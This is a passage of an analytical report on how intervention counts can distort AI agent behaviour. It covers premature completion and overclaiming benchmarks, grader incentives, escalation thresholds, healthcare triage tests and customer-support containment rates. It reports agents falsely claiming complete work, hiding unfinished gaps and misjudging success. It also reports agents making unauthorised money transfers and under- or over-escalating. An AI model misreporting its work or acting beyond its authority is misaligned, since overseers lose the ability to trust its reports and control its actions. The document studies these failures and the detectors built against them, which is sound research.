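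Clarifying questions are also less disruptive when an agent asks them early. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analyzed, human clients and freelancers brought up an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request within the first quarter of their exchange. At that stage, the client is still thinking about the job and the freelancer hasn't built anything on a wrong assumption. However, an agent can't always spot the gaps in a task at the start. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 could identify few of them until it had looked at the data.

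Developers can also make questions less disruptive. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the tool halves the disruption from a question, a 90% confidence threshold for proceeding without asking rises to 95%, and the agent should ask more often. An intervention count would show only the additional questions, because it weights a question the user answers at their convenience the same as one that stops the work overnight.

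## Declaring tasks done too early

An agent can also avoid a human intervention by reporting that a task is done before it has finished the work. The task closes with no request for help, so it counts as a success when measured by interventions. Somebody may find the unfinished work an hour or a month later and step in. If nobody does, it becomes a silent error, which never adds to the intervention count. Customer-service conversations that end because the customer gave up have the same effect on the figures.

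Suppose an agent has to review 100 files and has read 60. If it admits this, the user will probably tell it to read the rest, which is one intervention. If it claims to have read all 100, it causes dk interventions on average, where d is again the chance that somebody notices and k is the number of interventions that follow. The false claim therefore causes fewer interventions on average than the admission whenever dk is below 1, and the claim itself lowers d. Reading the other 40 files would cause no interventions, but an agent optimized only to minimize the count has little reason to do that work if people rarely notice skipped files.

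This section distinguishes three behaviors. An agent stops early if it ends the task with requested work undone. It overclaims if it reports work or completion that its own record contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. It fails to disclose a gap if its report leaves out the missing work without saying anything false about it. An agent can stop early without misleading anyone, for example by admitting that it stopped after 60 files, and it can overclaim even after finishing the whole job, for example by reporting a test it never ran. Early stopping isn't always an oversight, since some agents in HiL-Bench submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong.

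### What agents report when they stop early

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured these behaviors separately. Its test, OverclaimBench, appeared that September and contains five jobs: auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next sprint. Each job has between 100 and 519 files to review, with one to four planted defects. All the material fits in each proprietary model's context window, and no file is missing or broken, so an agent can finish without help. The instructions ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

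Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models used their developers' own command-line software, and the four open-weight models used Claude Code. A program counted a file as covered if the agent's tool records contained at least one line found only in that file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's reply and saved report with the list of files the agent had not covered.

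Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of these, left the gap undisclosed in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and undisclosed gaps as misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The last three columns of the table are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that missed files | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
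|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
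| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in fewer than a tenth of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in two-thirds of them it didn't mention the gap. A test that counted only false statements would rank it the most honest, even though its users were misled about as often as Claude Fable 5's. Claude Opus 5 admitted gaps more often than any other model and never just stayed silent about one, but it still claimed a complete review in most of its incomplete runs.

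The coverage measure counts a file as read if the agent read even one line of it, so it can overstate how much the agents read. Only 19.3% of runs read every line. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

One possible remedy is to divide the work among subagents, separate agents that the main agent assigns to parts of the job. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the other half. Requiring subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. However, it did not make agents more candid about unfinished work, as the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports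 still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had covered every file. The difference is probably due to unread evidence rather than the false claim itself. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 76.8%, and across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence but only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim matters because a user who reads that the review was complete may approve the release, whereas one who learns that the agent skipped 40 files can have them checked.

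These rates come from demanding jobs that the researchers designed to test thoroughness. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The researchers developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models generally. Most everyday tasks don't involve reading hundreds of files, so the rates don't measure how often an agent's "done" is false in ordinary use.

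### Agents that misjudge their own work

Agents sometimes check their work and still wrongly report success. In *DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to set up software released with research papers, the agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves, rather than running out of time or steps. They reported success in 60 of these and partial success in 32. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro together ended 32 failed runs themselves, and they ran a meaningful check before ending each one. But they tested the wrong thing, missed a requirement of the task, or used a check that was easier to pass than the benchmark's own.

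Robot tasks show this even more clearly, because an agent may be unable to see that it has failed. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot and, when they ended a task, state whether they had succeeded. A hidden program checked the result. GPT-6 Astra falsely reported success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 38 with one set of control software and 11 of 41 with another. These would not all count as overclaims under OverclaimBench's definition, because an agent judging from camera images may have had no record that contradicted its claim.

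However, the same three systems wrongly reported failure in only 2 of 126 successful attempts, compared with 27 false reports of success in 99 failed ones. Agents that were merely uncertain might err in both directions, though the difference could also arise if failures are harder to see than successes. Many failed attempts ended without a report because the agent ran out of moves or time, so the tendency to report success wrongly may be stronger or weaker than these figures suggest.

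False reports were less common when agents built other AI agents to order. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents the builders had tried to improve. In all nine contradicted reports, the builder claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the reports in which the builder admitted partial failure, which suggests that such admissions deserve more trust than claims of success. The delivered agents were poor, with the best builders averaging 19.1 out of 100 on agents built from scratch, so most reports on bad work were not demonstrably false.

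### Interventions postponed and added

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) examined 435 work reports sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It compared each report with the agent's earlier actions and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Of these, 100 contained two or more.

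This category includes wrong numbers and unsupported explanations of a bug as well as false completion. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success. The two percentages can't be multiplied to estimate how often reports overstate success, because users may be more likely to notice an unfinished job than a wrong explanation.

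Most of these agents had done real work. The three described here each had evidence that they had succeeded at something smaller than the task. One merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the user never got the change they had asked for. Another tested a plugin by itself with a simulated connection. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A third reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

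Yang and colleagues found that resolving a case after the false report took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took at least nine turns. The recorded time excludes gaps while the agent waited for the user, so it doesn't measure the user's labor or the delay to the project. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample of other conversations.

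These figures give a rough value for k. If each turn counts as an intervention and an honest report of the gap would have needed only one reply, false completions lower the expected number of interventions only if users notice fewer than about 23% of them (1 divided by 4.3). Above that rate, a false report postpones the intervention and adds several more. A developer might still miss the increase, because a user who discovers the problem the next day may open a new session. The original session then shows no interventions, and the correction may look like a new task.

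The estimate probably overstates the extra work. Some of the 4.3 turns went toward finishing the job, which would have taken some effort even after an honest report, and the study has no comparison group of matching honest reports. The study also can't be used to estimate d, the share of false completions that users notice, because it traced only cases that users noticed and agents admitted. To estimate d, a researcher could count how many of the 162 unfaithful reports in the random sample were ever questioned by users.

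### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

A common explanation for these reports is that training rewards work that looks finished. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, such as a person, another model or a set of tests, scores each attempt and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A grader that sees mainly the final report can't easily distinguish an agent that read 100 files from one that read 60 and claimed to have read all 100.

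Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a report that the work is complete, no points if it detects that the report is false, and r points for an honest report of partial work. If it detects a share v of false reports, a false report earns 1 − v points on average, which is more than r whenever v is below 1 − r. With r at 0.4, the grader must catch more than 60% of false reports for honest ones to score higher on average. If it gives no credit for partial work, an honest report of partial work can never score higher than a false report, however good the grader is, unless the grader subtracts points for false reports, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers to factual questions.

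Ryan Greenblatt made an influential version of the argument in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, and to a lesser extent Opus 4.6, often skipped the harder parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then presented long lists of accomplishments. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically said at once that it hadn't. Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks caused it, but doubts that the models were plotting to deceive.

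Greenblatt also suggests more ordinary incentives for stopping. Training may have penalized long answers, or an agent may have failed whenever it ran out of room for text. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it would have run out. These observations come mainly from one researcher's use of the models on unusually difficult work, and Greenblatt expected the problem to shrink considerably within a year.

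OpenAI has given a similar explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company wrote in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that its earlier o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but weaker than a controlled comparison.

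The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, all released after that change, still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody has tested the same models without the training, so this result doesn't show that the training failed. The training may have taught them to report that a task is impossible, while OverclaimBench's tasks are possible but tedious.

An experiment on o3 comes closer to testing the cause. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took versions of the model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred completing the task. The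 researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, so their beliefs about the grader must have caused the gap, which was far wider later in training. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model sacrifice honesty for completion. But the models were unfinished, and the test measured broken promises rather than false reports of the work done.

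Agents can stop early for reasons unrelated to honesty. Smyth and colleagues cite two studies of this. One, *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), trained agents to use websites, allowing at most 5, 10 or 20 steps per task and keeping only the successful attempts as examples. An agent trained with the 5-step limit often stopped too soon even when it was later allowed many more steps. It had seen only short successes, so it had learned to finish quickly.

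The other study, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025), tested agents that search the web. Raising the limit on each tool from 30 uses to 100 increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches per question only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck. Showing the agent its remaining budget after each step raised accuracy at the higher limit from 12.6% to 14.6%. Neither study examined whether the agents described their work truthfully, so the studies help explain why an agent stops but not why it then claims to have finished.

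OverclaimBench did not test any of these causes. Smyth and colleagues suggest that rewards for apparent completion may explain the behavior, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their work. As an alternative, they suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. It would then never have learned that doing the work matters more than reporting it, and its reports would stop matching its work only when the work became tedious.

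The link to intervention counts is weaker still. Counting interventions is like grading only the final report, since both favor an agent whose unfinished work goes unnoticed. These studies show that agents declare tasks done too early and that a model's beliefs about a grader can make it less honest. But none of them rewarded agents for causing fewer interventions, so they don't show that pressure to reduce interventions produced the false reports.

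### Checking completion against records

Developers can address false completion without knowing its cause. The simplest method is to prompt the agent to reconsider each time it declares a task complete. Software can send this prompt automatically, so the user doesn't have to be involved. When Shen and colleagues tried this with their web agent, it changed its next action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. However, repeated prompting sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

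A second model can review the work, but it needs the records as well as the report. Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups often persuaded AI reviewers, and that agents sometimes gave lenient instructions to reviewers they launched themselves. Yang and colleagues built a more systematic reviewer called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to identify each checkable claim in a report and compare it with the agent's earlier actions. It looks for the kinds of error they had found in the cases they classified. They used 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports to compare FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

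| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 (average score across faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

For example, FaithDetector detected that a list described as having "infinite scroll" actually had a "Load more" button, a mismatch the simple request missed. It also raised a false alarm over a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. It still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and nobody has tested whether its warnings improve users' decisions. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

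Another approach is to have a program, rather than the agent, decide when the agent may stop. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent submits a certificate of completion, and a program with fixed rules checks it against the task's requirements and a tamper-proof record of the agent's actions. *StateGate* (2026) applies a simpler rule to software analysis. Before the agent can leave the analysis stage, a program counts the agent's saved files to confirm that they cover the whole target. If any are missing, the agent receives a list of them and tries again. After a set number of failures, the system stops and reports the problem.

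Results from such checks are encouraging but mixed. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replayed 336 runs under two stopping rules. When the agent's own completion marker controlled stopping, 114 runs ended correctly, compared with 164 when the surrounding software did. Most of the errors this prevented came from missing markers rather than false claims. In 62 runs the session had ended because the agent omitted the marker, and in only 8 had it declared an unfinished task complete. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested eleven agents with a system that checks for premature endings and broken rules. It found consistent gains on telecom customer-service tasks and a general test of tool use, but mixed results on airline tasks.

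*VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed rule accepts any error it does not describe. A developer could easily build OverclaimBench's coverage measure into a review agent and reject "done" until the agent had opened every file, but the agent could satisfy that rule by glancing at each one. Even without such a rule, 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Tests used as rewards have the same weakness, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that a test that passes wrong solutions reinforces the behavior that produced them.

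Yang and colleagues also propose that the agent's report state what it checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. For the plugin that hung, they suggest reporting that it had started in 19 milliseconds with a simulated connection and that startup in the real program still needed checking. The user would probably have asked the agent to check. An intervention count would count that request against the agent, although it would have come before the failed attempt instead of after it.

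## Keeping decisions that should go to a human

An agent with no clarifying questions left may still not be the right one to decide. It may be too unsure of its answer, as with a complete but borderline loan application, or it may lack the authority. *Think Before You Act* describes a purchasing agent that intends to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier, although orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval. The agent should escalate the order to the manager, because more details about the order wouldn't give it permission.

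An agent scored on how few interventions it needs would do better to place a large order itself than to ask a manager for approval. If the manager would have approved the order, nobody will complain. But the company has still lost its control over large purchases, and it may not find out until an agent places an order that the manager would have refused.

An agent needs separate rules for when it is uncertain and when it lacks authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, or if the action is irreversible or would exceed a spending limit. The cost-based threshold derived earlier covers only the first condition. An agent without the authority to place the $45,000 order must escalate it even if it is 99.9% sure the order is right.

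Users often don't state these limits. As *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, someone may let an agent gather information but expect to keep control of the important decisions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts a run as unsafe if the agent treats silence or a pending request as consent.

### Inferring a model's threshold

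DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models choose between acting and escalating when they are unsure. They used records of what people had done and asked the models to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether reviewers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case along with a "signal", a sentence about how well a simple rule predicted similar cases. One signal was that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The model then made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The basic version of the test mentioned no costs.

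Because the signals differed in accuracy, the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to these points and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation, which they call the model's implicit threshold. A model with a low threshold acts even when its accuracy is low. (The paper's introduction describes low and high thresholds the other way round, but its results use this meaning.)

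The last column of the table shows how many times as bad as an escalation an error would have to be for each threshold to be right, using the formula 1 − c_l/c_w in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
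| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A model's size does not predict its threshold for escalating. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

To measure each model's self-estimated accuracy, the researchers removed the signal and recorded how often the model escalated. They then looked for which accuracy, when given in the signal, had produced the same escalation rate. For instance, if a model escalates 30% of cases without a signal and also 30% when the signal gives an accuracy of 85%, its self-estimated accuracy is 85%.

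By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

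Overconfidence and a low threshold are separate faults. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, yet it was one of the two models most inclined to escalate. Correcting only its confidence would make it escalate even more.

Both measures are approximate. The signal gives the accuracy of a simple rule, but a model may discount the rule or predict against it. For several models, escalation did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a straight line fits them poorly and the same escalation rate can correspond to more than one level of accuracy. These problems probably can't explain the gap between 53% and 91%, but a difference of a few points may mean little.

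The experiment does not show what caused any model's threshold. GPT-5-mini's low threshold is consistent with training that penalized interventions, but GPT-5-nano, from the same developer and generation, has a threshold 38 points higher. A company-wide preference for autonomy would not by itself explain that difference.

### Two agents with equal accuracy

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 loan applications, and both are right on 60% of the 400 hard cases, 80% of the 300 moderate cases and 95% of the 300 easy ones, or 76.5% overall. Agent A has GPT-5-mini's threshold of 53%, and agent B has GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91%. For simplicity, each agent knows its accuracy on each group, escalates every case in groups where that accuracy is below its threshold, and decides the rest itself. The person who receives an escalation always decides correctly.

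Agent A never escalates, and agent B escalates 700 applications. The table adds agent C, which has a threshold of 75%, and gives total costs as multiples of the cost of one escalation.

| Agent | Escalations | Errors | Cost if an error costs 2 | Cost if an error costs 4 | Cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (53%) | 0 | 235 | 470 | 940 | 2,350 |
| B (91%) | 700 | 15 | 730 | 760 | 850 |
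| C (75%) | 400 | 75 | 550 | 700 | 1,150 |

Agent A is cheaper than agent B only if an error costs less than about 3.2 times as much as an escalation. But A would score better on an intervention count whatever an error costs. Even if people noticed half of all errors and needed two interventions to fix each one, A would cause 235 interventions and B 715. The two agents judge loans equally well, so the difference comes only from how readily each acts on a doubtful judgment.

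Real work is more complicated than this example or the experiment behind it. A single threshold for all loans is wrong if the loans differ in size, because a mistake on a larger loan costs more. A yes-or-no choice also leaves out options an agent normally has, such as preparing a recommendation for someone else to approve or doing the reversible part of a job and leaving the rest.

The experiment also explicitly prompted every model to choose whether to escalate. An agent in the middle of a long task gets no such prompt and has to identify on its own the decisions that should go to someone else. Predictions counted as correct if they matched the human record, so predicting that a lender would approve a loan was correct whether or not the borrower repaid it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that binary tasks simplify real escalation decisions and that eight models is a small sample.

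### When a handover is required

Other tests start from a policy that determines which cases must go to a person. An agent can then fail by keeping a case it should have handed over or by handing over one it should have kept, and the test needs to report the two error rates separately. An agent that never escalates will have a high overall score if few cases require a handover, and so will one that always escalates if many do. For example, half of the cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* required immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have been right half the time.

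*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on invented healthcare tasks, such as updating a patient's notes or replying to a message. Each model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Of the 320 test cases, 100 required escalation, often because a danger sign appeared late or two sources contradicted each other. The models were told that missing an escalation was worse than escalating needlessly.

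| Model | Missed escalations | Required cases where it asked a question instead | Needless escalations | Missed, with controller | Needless, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 6% | 0% | 16% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 70% | 0% | 16% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48% | 44% | 1.4% | 12% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 10% | 1.8% | 16% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 29% | 1.8% | 24% | 7.3% |

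Llama-3.2-3B interrupted someone in 80% of the cases that required escalation, but usually only to ask a question. An intervention count would include those questions, even though the urgent cases were never flagged to a clinician as urgent. In one case, a patient requested a refill of thyroid medication and then mentioned palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma-3-4B named the likely condition in its reasoning but still asked for clarification.

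A confidence threshold would not have fixed this either. The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that escalated decisions when confidence was low, but it changed none of the models' actions.

The controller in the last two columns is a small program that also searches the text for contradictions, missing information and danger signs, and overrides the model when it finds enough of them. It cut missed escalations sharply but relied on exact wording. Its patterns matched "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", and one pattern for a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number". One author wrote the reference answers, no clinician checked them, and the test cases came from only 32 distinct scenarios, so the rates measure agreement with one policy.

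A larger product, OpenAI's consumer health tool ChatGPT Health, recommended too little care in some cases and too much in others. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The tool advises patients whether to see a doctor and how soon, but does not hand them over itself. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that patients could safely monitor at home (65%), it advised seeing a doctor. It missed none of 128 variants of textbook emergencies such as stroke.

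If we measured only how often the tool referred people to a clinician, all 64 emergency responses would count as handovers, including the 33 failures, where the referral came too late.

The 52% figure rests on four case descriptions covering two conditions, and an asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. It also depends on the test's format, which required a single-letter answer and prohibited questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the original versions of those four cases. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% when they answered in ordinary prose. But all of the failures in prose were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the four-level scale could record only as "24–48 hours". The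 study didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to read 52% as the rate at which users' emergencies go unrecognized.

An agent that carries out requests can fail to hand a case to a human even if it never gives bad advice. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026) had ten models book appointments, renew prescriptions and do similar jobs for simulated patients. The share of conversations with passing triage quality ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often fulfilled an administrative request without checking whether the patient's symptoms were urgent. A patient with chest pain who asks for an appointment next week may get one, and the conversation will look like a completed task that needed no human.

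*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) covers a wider range of work with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should proceed in one version of each task, and a single change means it should stop in the other. Across 17 models, agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should proceed and 59.1% when they should stop. Stopping could mean refusing or asking a question as well as escalating, so the second figure doesn't measure handovers alone.

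In some of the failures in *AgentAbstain*, agents clearly exceeded their authority. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds. Agents were no more likely to stop when an action would change something, such as sending money, than when they were only writing a report. In another 17.8% of the runs where they should have stopped, they took no harmful action but didn't explain that they had stopped, so the user would not have known there was a decision to make.

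There is less evidence from customer service. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that more than 90% of its own triage agent's handovers were needed, and that the agent made more than 90% of the handovers it should have. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examined 11 failures by GPT-5-mini on tau2-bench, a customer-service test. In one, the agent transferred the customer instead of troubleshooting, and in four it never tried the right fix. The sample is too small to estimate how often either mistake occurs.

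The definition of a handover matters too. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an automated check that first determines whether a conversation warranted a human and then whether the agent's reply connected the customer to one. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as connecting them.

Handing over late can also lose much of the benefit of involving a human. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) used a field experiment at Alibaba to compare chats that moved from an AI agent to a human worker for different reasons. When the agent had reached a technical limit, customer ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of chats that humans handled throughout. When software called in a human because the customer was already frustrated, the human was much less able to rescue the conversation. Frustrated customers may also have had harder problems, so timing may not explain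 the whole difference.

### Agents that escalate too much

Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B escalate too much, the opposite fault to GPT-5-mini. Their thresholds are above 100%, which means that the line fitted to each model's behavior stays above 50% escalation even where the model's prediction is certain to be right. No ratio of costs can justify this, because escalating a prediction that is certain to be right takes labor and prevents no errors.

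A high escalation rate is not always a fault. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. With a signal, the models escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases, and without one, Mistral Small 24B escalated all of them. The researchers consider this appropriate for questions with no objectively correct answer. Escalating is also the better choice if an error is four times as bad as an escalation, because a model should then decide alone only when it is at least 75% likely to match people's choices, and even with a signal the models matched them only 61–70% of the time.

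Needless escalations become a larger problem when few cases are urgent. In the healthcare test by Zheng and colleagues, 31% of cases required escalation. If only 10 of every 1,000 patient messages required it, Llama-3.2-3B with the controller would escalate about 8 of those 10 and about 153 of the other 990. About 95% of the escalated messages would then not need a clinician, and clinicians might begin to skim them.

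Experts can disagree about whether an escalation was needless. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) compared an agent that monitors patients' readings at home with the majority judgment of human experts. The agent rated 22.5% of 467 readings as more urgent than the experts did and 8.1% as less urgent. Two physicians re-graded the 17 cases where the agent's rating exceeded the experts' by the most. One agreed with the experts in only two cases and the other in one. Many of the agent's higher ratings were based on a trend over several days, which a single reading doesn't show.

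If a developer only lowers an agent's threshold for escalating to a human, the agent will miss fewer necessary escalations but make more needless ones. An agent that distinguishes cases better can reduce both errors. *ALLMTS* (2026) compared three ways of using GPT-5.2 to triage the same 50 cases. Two earlier methods relied on the model's own medical knowledge and assigned too little urgency in 10% and 18% of cases and too much in 20% and 24%. The third applied explicit triage rules and assigned too little urgency in one case (2%) and too much in none. One model can also make fewer errors of both kinds than another. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about respiratory illness, ChatGPT-5.5 assigned too little urgency in 4.7% of responses and too much in 5.3%, compared with 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok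 4.1.

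## Rewarding low counts in customer support and driverless-car testing

Contracts and published figures can push a developer to lower an agent's intervention count, even if the count is never used in training. If a software company earns money only when its agent handles a conversation alone, or if newspapers rank car developers by how rarely a test driver takes over, the company has a reason to choose prompts, settings or test routes that keep the count low. In 2026, the software company Intercom and the state of California each changed a count of this kind.

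### What the containment rate counts

Companies that use AI agents for customer support often track the containment rate, the share of customer conversations that end without reaching a human employee. The rate is easy to calculate because software records every transfer, but it includes these conversations whether or not the agent helped the customer. Suppose three customers ask an airline's agent about refunds. The agent answers the first correctly. It tells the second that a non-refundable ticket is refundable, and the customer leaves satisfied. It sends the third the same irrelevant paragraph twice, and the customer gives up. None of them reaches an employee, so the containment rate for these conversations is 100%.

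CallMiner, which sells AI agents and software for analyzing customer calls, criticizes containment rate as a measure in Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* (January 2026). The article's writer had used a chatbot to try to stop a subscription from renewing. The chatbot acknowledged that its own system showed the wrong end date but kept repeating how cancellation should work until the writer demanded a human. CallMiner suspects that whoever ran the chatbot wanted a high containment rate, but a chatbot with no instructions for a wrong date might behave the same way.

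The article compares containment with average handle time, the length of a typical call, which call centers have long tried to reduce. According to CallMiner, workers responded by rushing customers and disconnecting complicated calls. CallMiner gives no figures, but its account fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which workers neglect whatever the employer doesn't measure.

Definitions of containment vary. CallMiner counts an abandoned conversation as a failure, so the airline customer who gave up would not count as contained. But software can't easily recognize abandonment after an answer, because the record shows an answer followed by silence whether the customer left because the answer was helpful or because it was useless.

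### How Intercom charges for Fin

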